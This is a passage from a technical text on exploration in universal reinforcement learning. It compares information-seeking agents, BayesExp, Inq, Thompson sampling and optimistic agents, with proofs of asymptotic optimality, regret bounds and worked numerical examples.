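An agent is in one of the two environments from the earlier lever example, with weight ¾ on A and ¼ on B. At each step it can toss a coin, pull the lever, or read a label. The coin is fair in both environments, the lever pays out with probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and the label correctly names the environment. Each action has two possible results.

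| Action | Entropy-seeking value (bits) | Information-seeking value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pull the lever | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Read the label | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The two agents rank the actions in opposite orders. Each agent has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about its environment, and reading the label removes all of it. Tossing the coin removes none, but its result is the hardest to predict, so the entropy-seeker tosses it. It keeps doing so forever, even if it plans further ahead, because no action can yield more than 1 bit of entropy per step and the coin yields that every time.

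The two measures are related by

$$\text{entropy of the percept under }\xi=\text{information gain}+\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\cdot\text{entropy of the percept under }\nu.$$

The last term is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew its environment. For the lever, this noise accounts for 0.72 of the 0.93 bits. An information-seeker with no label to read will pull the lever repeatedly, but it can expect to gain a total of only 0.81 bits, so the pulls gradually lose their value. In deterministic environments the noise term is zero, and the two agents behave identically.

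The same contrast appears in a grid-world demonstration where one tile produces random observations and no reward. The entropy-seeking agents get stuck watching that tile, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores the rest of the grid.

The gain is positive only on average. If the lever pays out, the two weights become almost equal, and the agent's uncertainty rises from 0.81 to 0.99 bits. If it doesn't, the uncertainty falls to 0.39 bits.

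Leike shows that the entropy-seeker can also fail without noise in the usual sense. Some programs in AIXI's class stop producing percepts, so their percept probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose action $\alpha$ returns 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. Action $\beta$ returns 0 with probability 0.5 in both. With equal weights on the two environments, the entropy-seeker's formula gives $\alpha$ a value of 0.43 and $\beta$ a value of 0.5. The entropy-seeker therefore chooses $\beta$, even though only $\alpha$ can reveal which environment it is in.

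### Learning about actions the agent does not take

A Bayes-optimal agent eventually predicts the results of its own policy correctly, but it may stay wrong about other policies. An information-seeker learns about those as well. Since one term of a sum can't exceed the sum, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}_m(\mu^\pi,\xi^\pi\mid h_{<t})\;\le\;\frac{V^{\pi,m}_{\text{IG}}(h_{<t})}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}\;\le\;\frac{V^{*,m}_{\text{IG}}(h_{<t})}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}.$$

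The left side is the error in the agent's predictions about $\pi$. The numerator on the right is the information the agent could gain from the best available experiment. The agent keeps performing that experiment, and if its prior has finite entropy, the total information it can gain is limited, so the numerator goes to zero. With probability 1, the denominator, which is the weight of the true environment, does not go to zero. The error therefore goes to zero for every policy, including those the agent never follows.

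*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that both knowledge-seekers are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. This doesn't contradict the negative theorem about deterministic policies, because that theorem concerns reward, which a knowledge-seeker doesn't have.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This fits its goal, since a trapped agent usually has little left to learn.

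### BayesExp, line by line

An agent that only seeks knowledge never uses it to collect reward. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in the thesis *Theory of general reinforcement learning* (2013), alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. The designer chooses a sequence of positive numbers $\varepsilon_1\ge\varepsilon_2\ge\dots$ that tends to zero, and the agent repeats the following:

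1. Compute the most information that any policy can be expected to gain over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
2. If this exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, follow the policy that gains the most for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Otherwise, take one Bayes-optimal step.

The number $\varepsilon_t$ is the least information worth exploring for, and it also determines how long the agent explores. As $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks, the agent explores for smaller gains in information and spends longer on each exploration.

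In the earlier example, the agent has a safe action worth 0.6 and an untried action that it thinks is good with probability 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy never tries the second action. Trying it would yield 0.081 bits of information, so BayesExp does so once the threshold falls below that value. At a threshold of 0.08, the exploration phase lasts 252 steps, although the first step reveals whether the action is good. The agent has nothing to learn in the other 251 steps, so its choice of action in them is arbitrary.

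The same rule lets the agent overcome a dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ in the earlier example with two levers, pulling the forbidden lever once would yield 0.47 bits of information, so BayesExp pulls it as soon as the threshold falls below that. The rule ignores how much reward the experiment might lose. In the trap example, the Bayes-optimal agent avoids the dangerous action, but BayesExp takes it even earlier than the forbidden lever because the action yields 0.88 bits.

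An agent with a fixed threshold would never answer some questions. If the untried action were good with probability 0.001, trying it would yield only 0.011 bits of information, so an agent with a threshold of 0.05 bits would never try it.

### Why the exploration stays within a budget

Each exploration phase that starts by step $n$ has an expected gain of more than $\varepsilon_n$, and all the phases together can't be expected to gain more than the entropy of the prior. By the agent's own beliefs, the expected number of phases up to step $n$ is therefore at most

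$$\frac{\text{entropy of the prior}}{\varepsilon_n}.$$

Suppose the prior has an entropy of 10 bits, the discount factor is 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$.

| Step $n$ | Threshold $\varepsilon_n$ | Expected phases, at most | Steps per phase, at most | Share of lifetime, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.01 | 1,000 | 459 | 46% |
| $10^9$ | 0.001 | 10,000 | 688 | 0.7% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 917 | 0.009% |

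In the true environment, the bound on the number of phases is larger by a factor of up to $1/w(\mu)$. That factor is constant, so the share still goes to zero.

The argument requires a prior with finite entropy, which the plain simplicity prior $2^{-K(\nu)}$ doesn't guarantee. Cohen and colleagues, whose agent has the same kind of budget, therefore use weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$.

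A limited budget still allows the agent to explore infinitely often. In the room and corridor example, each further test of the corridor yields less information, but the threshold eventually falls low enough to allow another test.

Between phases, no policy can be expected to yield more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits over the effective horizon. By the inequality above, the agent then predicts every policy almost correctly once $\varepsilon_t$ is small, so the policy it thinks best is nearly the best one. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of its class, including those that involve chance, if the horizon never shrinks with age and

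$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t\,t}\to0.$$

Up to a constant, this is the share of its lifetime the agent can spend exploring. A suitable sequence exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, a condition every deterministic policy has to meet anyway.

BayesExp can't be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, because it is deterministic.

### A version with a finite bound

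*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) applies the idea to a known list of $K$ environments and proves an upper bound on the number of steps the agent can get wrong. Its algorithm is also called BayesExp, but it uses a fixed threshold and replaces information gain with the total variation distance between predictions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event.

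The agent considers only the Bayes-optimal policy and the best policy for each remaining environment. For each policy, it finds the largest distance between the mixture's predictions and those of any remaining environment over one effective horizon. If the largest of these distances exceeds $\varepsilon/4$, the agent follows the corresponding policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step.

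Every environment has a counter, to which the agent adds the squared distance between that environment's predictions and the mixture's. The mixture converges to the truth, so the counter of the true environment is very likely to stay below $\log(4K/\delta^2)$. The agent discards any environment whose counter passes this limit. Each exploration phase raises at least one of the $K$ counters by more than $\varepsilon^2/16$, so there can be at most

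$$\frac{16K}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{4K}{\delta^2}$$

phases, whatever happens.

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all but

$$\frac{416\,K\,H(\varepsilon/12)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{4K}{\delta^2}$$

steps. Exploration phases account for only 16 of the 416. The rest covers steps at which the agent is exploiting but is likely to start exploring soon, which lowers its value in advance. For two environments, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 25 million steps. The bound for the 2013 algorithm was more than a trillion.

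Lattimore and Hutter also give a class of environments in which no algorithm can do much better. One action always gives a reward of ½, and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above or slightly below ½. The environments differ in when this probability changes from one value to the other. The agent must test the uncertain action about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac K\delta$ times at each possible switching time. With a refinement for long horizons, the lower bound matches the upper bound except for a single logarithmic factor.

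The algorithm learns faster when the environments are easy to tell apart. Suppose an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses among ten levers, one of which pays out with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.25. For $\delta=0.1$, a separate theorem gives an upper bound of about 4,000 errors. The general formula gives a bound of more than 3 million at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

### Inq's expeditions

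The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, was the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, provided its horizon is bounded. Like BayesExp, it plans experiments for their information gain. The main difference is that Inq never commits to carrying out an experiment it has planned.

An $m$-step expedition is a plan for the next $m$ steps that says what to do after every possible percept. For each length $m$, Inq finds the expedition with the highest information gain. It also keeps track of expeditions that it could have started $k$ steps ago and would still be on. At every step, it takes the action prescribed by the expedition of length $m$ that began $k$ steps ago with probability

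$$\rho(h_{<t},m,k)=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V_{\text{IG}}(m,k)\Big\}.$$

Here $V_{\text{IG}}(m,k)$ is the expected information gain of the expedition, calculated at its start, and $\eta$ is a constant the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term keeps the probabilities from summing to more than 1 and makes long expeditions rare. The second term makes exploration fade as the agent has less left to learn.

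| Length $m$ | Highest chance of taking one expedition's next action | Same, all starting points together | Chance of completing it by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | 1/110 | about $4\times10^{-31}$ |

To complete a ten-step expedition, Inq generally has to choose it anew at every step. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but explain that if an agent always finished the expeditions it started, its value would drop sharply infinitely often, as happens with BayesExp. Inq decides at random at every step whether to explore, so a small chance of exploring lowers its value only slightly, and it can keep exploring for as long as there is anything left to learn.

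### The proof of strong optimality

The proof has six steps:

1. The weight of the true environment never approaches zero, with probability 1. In the true environment, the expected value of $1/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$ at the next step always equals its current value. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite limit.
2. The chance of taking each expedition goes to zero. If Inq would take an expedition's action with probability $\rho$, it completes the expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$ and then expects to gain at least $\rho/\eta$. The expected gain is therefore at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$. Only a finite amount of information exists in total, so for expeditions of a given length starting at each step $t$,
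$$\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\sum_t\rho_t^{\,m+1}\Big]\le\frac{m\,\eta\cdot\text{entropy of the prior}}{w(\mu)}.$$
A finite sum leaves room for only finitely many values of $\rho_t$ above any given level.
3. The total chance of exploring goes to zero as well. Expeditions of 1,000 steps or more never have a combined probability above 1/1,000, because of the cap. The same holds for any other length and its reciprocal, and the shorter expeditions are finite in number.
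4. Since the cap for each length is a fixed positive number, $\rho$ can go to zero only if the information gain does. The best expedition of each length therefore becomes uninformative, and so does every other plan of that length.
5. Inq's predictions about every plan of a given length then become correct, by the inequality used for the information-seeker.
6. Choose $m$ so that the rewards after $m$ steps hardly matter. Inq now estimates the truly best plan almost correctly, and the plan it prefers looks at least as good. That plan's real value is also close to the estimate, and Inq follows it for $m$ steps with a probability close to 1. The value gap therefore goes to zero.

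Step 6 requires a bounded horizon, because a single $m$ has to work at every age. Inq's predictions become accurate for the next 100 steps, and later for the next 1,000, but they are not guaranteed to become accurate for the next $t$ steps by step $t$. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

The inequality in step 2 also shows that the theorem guarantees little about speed. With $\eta=1$, a prior entropy of 10 bits and a weight of 0.01 on the true environment, the inequality allows Inq's chance of taking a two-step expedition to stay at its maximum for about 3.5 million steps, or about $3\times10^{37}$ steps for a ten-step expedition.

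### The grid-world experiment

Cohen and colleagues used *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demo for universal reinforcement learning agents, to compare an approximate version of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) ranks the three by their guarantees of asymptotic optimality, which are strong for Inq, weak for BayesExp and in mean for Thompson sampling.

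The agents moved around grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. One cell in each grid contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered. The discount factor was 0.99. At each step, the agents planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures for each search. Inq's constant $\eta$ was 1. The results are averages over 50 runs.

On the small grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the large one, Inq and BayesExp were again similar, and both did better than Thompson sampling. The paper attributes this to Thompson sampling often drawing an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away. The planner then finds no reward to aim for, so the agent moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit cells they haven't seen. The paper plots reward over time but gives no table of scores.

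This result supports exploring for information when an agent can't plan far ahead. We can't learn much from it about the difference between Inq and BayesExp, because strong and weak optimality differ only in the long run. The task is also easy for both agents because, as the paper notes, exploring a grid well just means visiting new cells. Inq's expeditions had at most six steps, while opposite corners of the large grid are 38 moves apart.

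### What each agent has to compute

AIXI and the entropy-seeker need only the mixture's probabilities for future percepts. An information-seeker must also compute how its weights would change after each possible future, so it needs the separate environments as well as the mixture. At the start of each phase or exploitation step, BayesExp plans once for information, then again for reward if it decides not to explore.

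Inq needs more computation than BayesExp. Its definition involves expeditions of every length, though it can draw a random number first and go through the expeditions only until it has determined which action that number selects. In the experiment, expeditions are limited to six steps, which leaves 21 combinations of length and starting point. The approximate version of Inq runs one search for each combination and one for reward, 22 in all, while BayesExp needs at most two.

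None of the three agents can run on the class of all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues add that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in this class, even with access to random numbers. All three agents become computable if the class is finite.

### Irrelevant facts at full price

Information gain excludes noise but does not distinguish useful facts from useless ones. Suppose the agent with the safe and the untried action also has a book of a million pages, each containing a 0 or a 1 that never changes. The agent considers both digits equally likely on every page, and none of them affects any reward. Reading a page yields a full bit of information because its digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, is a lasting fact about the environment. Trying the untried action yields only 0.081 bits, so an information-seeking agent reads all million pages first, as does BayesExp in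 its exploration phases. If the untried action is good, the agent loses at least 0.4 in reward for each step of the delay.

The book doesn't affect the theorems, because a million steps make no difference in the limit, but the objection is serious for an agent with a limited lifetime.

*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives an example of three levers whose rewards are equally noisy and average 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Each pull is equally informative about its own lever, so an agent that maximizes information keeps pulling the third lever at a constant rate, long after it is clear that it is bad. To find the best lever, the agent needs to compare only the first two closely.

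Leike proposes a measure that takes reward into account:

$$\mathrm{EP}(h_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\big|V^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu(h_{<t})-\hat V^{\pi^*_\nu}(h_{<t})\big|.$$

For each environment, it takes the policy that would be best there and compares that policy's value in the environment with the agent's estimate $\hat V$. In the book example, the untried action is worth 1 in the good environment, but the agent estimates it at 0.01. That environment has weight 0.01, so it contributes about 0.0099. In the bad environment, the safe action is worth 0.6, as the agent expects, so that environment contributes zero. Reading the book leaves the total unchanged, while trying the action reduces it to zero.

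An agent that drives this quantity to zero, and gradually switches to the policy it thinks best, learns to act optimally. Conversely, if each environment has a clearly unique best policy, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean must drive the quantity to zero. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had earlier proposed measuring information about which policy is best. Their measure has the same two properties but is not on the scale of rewards, so it is harder to weigh against the reward lost by experimenting. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats what information to seek, how to seek it and what to retain as separate design questions.

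Leike tested the new measure on four levers that gave a reward with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The agent always took the action expected to reduce the measure most. After 10,000 steps it had lost less reward than UCB1, a standard bandit method, but it did not beat Thompson sampling. Leike adds that this rule is generally not a good way to collect reward in more complex environments, such as Markov decision processes.

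## Exploring by planning with one sampled or optimistic model

BayesExp and Inq explore because they seek information as well as reward. Another way to make an agent explore is to keep reward as its only goal and change the model it plans with. The agent plans in a single environment instead of the mixture $\xi$. It either draws that environment at random from its beliefs or picks the one where it could earn the most reward. It then acts as if this environment were the true one and learns from its mistakes.

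### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the random version for bandits in 1933, and Malcolm Strens adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2000. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extend it to any countable class of environments. Their agent has a sequence of positive numbers $\varepsilon_t$ that decreases to zero, and it repeats two steps:

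1. Draw one environment $\rho$, with probability equal to its current weight $w(\rho\mid h_{<t})$.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, that is, for one effective horizon.

A Bayes-optimal agent averages over environments and then plans once. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, describes Thompson sampling as averaging over optimal policies instead. The agent therefore follows the optimal policy for a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 in about one draw in a hundred, even if planning with the full mixture would never choose that policy.

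Suppose the agent has a safe action worth 0.6 and an untried action to which it assigns a 0.01 probability of being good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy never tries the second action. Thompson sampling tries it as soon as it draws the good environment. If $\varepsilon_t$ stays at 0.01 until then, each draw lasts 459 steps, and the trial comes after about 45,000 steps on average. If the action gives 1, every later draw is the good environment. If it gives 0, the algorithm as stated keeps playing it for the rest of the 459 steps, losing about 275 in reward, and then never draws the good environment again.

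Sampling overcomes a dogmatic prior in the same way. In the example with two levers, the ordinary environments keep a total weight of 0.1 as long as the agent avoids the forbidden lever. Each draw therefore has a one in ten chance of making the agent pull that lever, and one pull is enough to end the prior's effect.

### Why the agent keeps its sample for a while

Keeping a sample after new evidence comes in can be useful, because an agent that draws a new environment at every step may not finish a long experiment. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) compares such an agent with a Bayes-optimal one on a chain of $2x+1$ states. The agent starts in the middle and knows that one of the two ends gives a reward, but not which. Each new draw sends the resampling agent left or right with equal probability. With 20 states on each side, it needs 400 steps on average to reach an end, whereas an agent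 that picks a direction and keeps to it needs 20. The resampling agent has about a one in 500,000 chance of reaching an end in 20 steps.

Resampling at each state is worse when one wrong step ends the attempt. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) considers a chain that the agent leaves for good when it stops going right. An agent that draws a new sample at each state leaves with probability ½ each time. Going right a few times and then leaving isn't optimal in any environment the agent believes in, so an agent that followed a single sample would never do it. The resampling agent does it only because it combines parts of plans made for different samples.

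It is easy to decide how long to keep a sample if the task comes in episodes. Without episodes, the effective horizon is a natural choice because it is how far ahead the sampled plan looks. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022), the agent instead draws a new sample with a fixed probability $p$ at each step and plans with the discount factor $1-p$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a sample lasts 100 steps on average.

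### Convergence in mean, and why it holds

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment $\mu$ in the class, the Thompson sampling policy $\pi_T$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E^{\pi_T}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\to0.$$

This is asymptotic optimality in mean. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the probability of a gap larger than any fixed positive size going to zero. The theorem covers environments that involve chance and, unlike the BayesExp theorem, puts no condition on how fast the horizon grows.

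Any Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of its own policy. The proof must show that this agent also learns to predict the results of the policies it might need. The proof works because $\pi_T$ contains part of the optimal policy for every environment the agent still finds plausible.

1. With probability 1, the weights converge, and the weight of $\mu$ doesn't go to zero. From some late step on, a finite set of environments has nearly all the weight, and each of them keeps at least some weight $w_{\min}>0$.
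2. Nearly all the remaining weight is on environments that predict almost the same results for $\pi_T$ as $\mu$ does.
3. Suppose that a sampled environment $\rho$ and $\mu$ disagreed by an amount $d$ about what the optimal policy for some plausible $\nu$ would lead to. The agent draws $\nu$ with probability at least $w_{\min}$, and draws it again next time with probability at least $w_{\min}$. Two draws in a row cover a full horizon from any step during the first. So $\rho$ and $\mu$ would disagree about $\pi_T$ by at least $w_{\min}^2d$. That disagreement is vanishing, so $d$ must vanish too.
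4. Therefore $\rho$ and $\mu$ give almost the same value to $\pi^*_\mu$ and to $\pi^*_\rho$. If they differ by at most $\eta$, then
$$V^*_\mu\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho+\eta\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho+\eta\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu+2\eta.$$
The middle step holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$.

The agent may still draw one of the implausible environments, but waiting long enough makes the probability of this arbitrarily small. Step 3 also shows why the theorem gives no rate of convergence. If $w_{\min}$ is 0.01, the agent has to predict the results of its own behaviour 10,000 times more accurately than those of the other policies.

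The convergence does not hold in the strong form. In a counterexample that Leike and colleagues developed with Stuart Armstrong, the agent receives a reward of ½ per step at home and can walk down a passage, receiving nothing on the way. In one environment the passage never leads to a reward. In each of the others, the far end gives a reward of 1 from some step $k$ onwards, and $k$ can be any number, so the agent has to keep checking. Each time it enters the passage in the first environment, its best option is to turn back at once, but it continues to the end because it is committed to its sample. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap between its value and the optimal value is then at least 0.045, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often.

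Leike and colleagues expected that resampling at every step could remove this problem if the discounting met strong conditions. Inq later achieved strong optimality in a similar way. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, which doesn't follow from convergence in mean.

All of this requires $\mu$ to be in the class. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies what Thompson sampling does with two actions when its models are wrong. In the case it calls self-confirming, each action produces evidence for the model that recommends it, so the agent's beliefs settle on one model or the other by chance. More generally, the agent can lose reward forever when the evidence moves its beliefs away from the better action.

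### Recoverability and regret

A small value gap means that the agent does well from where it is now, which may be a place it should never have gone to. Regret also counts what it lost on the way:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb E^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\Big].$$

This is the total undiscounted reward that the agent has given up after $m$ steps, compared with the best policy for those $m$ steps. In a trap, the value gap is zero but regret grows at every step. Asymptotic optimality can therefore say something about regret only if the environment lets the agent recover. Leike and colleagues call $\mu$ recoverable if

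$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb E^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to0.$$

Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy from the start, while another follows the worst possible policy until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal one. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values at step $t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows.

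Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discounting. Suppose a mistake can leave the agent ten steps away from a place that gives a reward of 1 per step, with no reward on the way back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best value it can then achieve is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ of what it would have been without the mistake, however late the mistake happens. The environment therefore isn't recoverable, even though the agent can always return. With the weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, whose horizon grows roughly like $\sqrt t$, the same ten steps reduce the value by about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite-state problem in which the agent can always find its way back is recoverable, even if the agent observes only part of the state.

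The regret theorem says that $R_m(\pi,\mu)/m\to0$ if $\mu$ is recoverable, $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean, and the discounting meets three conditions:

- Every weight $\gamma_t$ is positive. At a step with weight zero, the agent wouldn't care how much reward it lost.
- The weights never increase. Otherwise the agent could put its costly actions at the steps that count for little.
- The horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If it grew in proportion, the agent might spend a fixed share of its life on experiments.

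To see how the pieces fit together, let $d_t$ be the difference in expected reward at step $t$ between the best policy for the first $m$ steps and the agent. Because of recoverability, the other policy can't have reached a much better position than the agent at a late step. Because of asymptotic optimality, the agent makes nearly the best of its position. So from some step $t_0$ on, the discounted average of all future differences stays below $\varepsilon$. A lemma then turns these discounted averages into a bound on the plain average loss per step:

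$$\frac{d_1+\dots+d_m}{m}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac1m\Big[H_m(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}+(1-\varepsilon)\,t_0+\varepsilon\Big].$$

With $t_0=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this allows a total loss of about 11,500 after a million steps, or a little over 1% of the reward available. The theorem doesn't give the size of $t_0$, though, and for Thompson sampling nobody knows it in general.

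Without recoverability, even an agent that knows $\mu$ can have regret that grows linearly with time. Suppose it can choose either a reward of ½ per step forever, or a reward of 1 per step for three steps and then nothing. With a discount factor of ½, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second 0.875. The optimal policy therefore takes the second option, and from the fourth step on it receives ½ less per step than it would have under the first.

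Definite rates are possible in smaller classes. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study Markov decision processes with $S$ states and $A$ actions that restart after every $H$ steps. They prove that plain Thompson sampling, with one draw per episode, has a regret over $K$ episodes of at most about

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K},$$

up to constants, logarithms and a smaller term. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. For ten states, two actions and ten steps, it comes to roughly 0.1 per episode after two million episodes, out of a possible 10. The result holds for any prior, even one that links all the unknown quantities, which earlier proofs of sharp rates had excluded.

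The regret in this theorem is an average over environments drawn from the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the agent can therefore still learn slowly in some hard environments. An environment with prior weight 0.01 could have up to a hundred times the average regret. Leike and colleagues' theorem gives no rate, but it holds in each environment separately.

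### Optimism

The optimistic agent leaves nothing to chance. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* begins with a finite class of $N$ deterministic environments. Let $\mathcal M_t$ be those that agree with the history so far. The agent picks

$$(\pi^*,\nu^*)\in\arg\max_{\pi,\;\nu\in\mathcal M_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}),$$

the environment in which it could get the most, together with the policy that would get it. It follows $\pi^*$ until a percept contradicts $\nu^*$. Then it drops every environment that the history has ruled out and picks again.

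Since $\mu$ is one of the candidates, the optimal value in $\nu^*$ is at least as high as the optimal value in $\mu$. If every percept matches the prediction of $\nu^*$, the agent achieves this value and so acts optimally, even if $\nu^*$ is false. The agent can get less only if it receives a percept that $\nu^*$ didn't predict, and that percept eliminates $\nu^*$. With $N$ environments this can happen at most $N-1$ times, because no percept ever eliminates $\mu$. After the last elimination, the agent is exactly optimal at every step.

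The agent with the safe action would try the other one immediately, however unlikely it is to be good, because the good environment promises 1 and the bad one only 0.6. If it gets 0, it goes back to the safe action, one step later. (Here the discount factor is again 0.99, and the Thompson sampler keeps each sample for 459 steps.)

| Probability that the untried action is good | Bayes-optimal agent | Thompson sampling, average wait | Optimistic agent |
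|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | tries at once | about 1,100 steps | tries at once |
| 0.01 | never tries | about 45,000 steps | tries at once |
| 0.001 | never tries | about 459,000 steps | tries at once |

The proof also relies on time consistency. With geometric discounting, an environment that looked best when the agent chose it still looks best later, as long as its predictions have come true, so the agent has no reason to switch plans halfway.

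A contradiction may come very late, so there is no limit on when the agent becomes exactly optimal. But there is a limit on how many steps it can get badly wrong. If the predictions of $\nu^*$ hold for one more effective horizon, the agent's value is already within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Larger gaps can occur only during the last horizon before a contradiction. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of such steps is at most

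$$(N-1)\,\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For 100 environments, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 45,600.

The bound is linear in $N$, which no algorithm can avoid in general, and $N$ can be enormous. For example, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible environments that always show the same values of 20 binary features. Sunehag and Hutter get a much better bound by building environments out of laws, each of which predicts only some of the features. This example needs only 40 laws, one for each value of each feature, and each environment uses 20 of them. When a prediction fails, the agent discards the law behind it and every environment that contains that law, so it can be contradicted at most 20 times instead of about a million. The laws in an environment must never contradict each other, because otherwise the agent could reject only the combination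 of laws, not an individual law.

### Optimism with chance and with infinitely many environments

In stochastic environments, observations may never contradict a false model outright, so the agent needs a threshold $z$. It drops an environment when the probability that environment assigns to the history falls below $z$ times the highest probability any environment assigns to it. For example, if a lever pays out with probability 0.2 but the optimistic model predicts 0.8, each pull lowers that model's relative probability by a factor of about 2.3 on average. With $z=0.0001$, the agent drops the model after about 11 pulls.

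The agent may also drop the true environment $\mu$ by bad luck. The chance that a given false environment ever looks $1/z$ times as probable as $\mu$ is at most $z$. So with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$, the agent keeps $\mu$ forever and its value gap goes to zero. For 101 environments and $z=0.0001$, this lower bound is 99%. A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to drop $\mu$, but the agent then takes longer to discard false environments that promise high reward. The agent also has to choose its model again at every step, because a stochastic model can stop being the most favourable one before the agent rules it out.

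Sunehag and Hutter show that if an agent looks only one step ahead, a more careful rule for dropping environments limits its errors to about $N/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. They conjecture a similar bound for longer horizons.

With infinitely many environments, the agent's optimistic expectations may keep failing forever, and there may be no most favourable environment. Sunehag and Hutter therefore start with a finite set and add the others one by one. The designer chooses a budget that grows with time, say $\sqrt t$. The agent adds the next environment only while the number of steps at which its models disagreed about its chosen action is within the budget. In deterministic environments, a one-step agent then makes at most about $\sqrt t$ errors by step $t$, plus those it makes before the true environment is added. This gives weak asymptotic optimality. A slower-growing budget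 leads to fewer errors in the long run but delays adding the true environment, and the agent never knows whether its set already contains it.

The same method doesn't give this guarantee for infinite stochastic classes. Each new environment can start a finite but arbitrarily long period of confusion, and no budget set in advance can allow for that.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI is asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in any environment $\mu$ where, from some step on, $V^*_\xi$ never falls below $V^*_\mu$. AIXI can therefore fail only where it keeps underestimating the value it could achieve. Sunehag and Hutter suggest making the agent more optimistic by giving it several mixtures, based on different universal machines, and having it plan with whichever gives the highest value. Then only one mixture's value has to be high enough at any time. In the example with two levers, an agent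 with both an ordinary and a dogmatic prior would expect 1 per step under the ordinary prior and 0.2 under the dogmatic one, so it would pull the better lever. But a finite set of mixtures may still be too pessimistic. In the room and corridor example, for instance, all of them may eventually give a value of about ½.

### Choosing between the two

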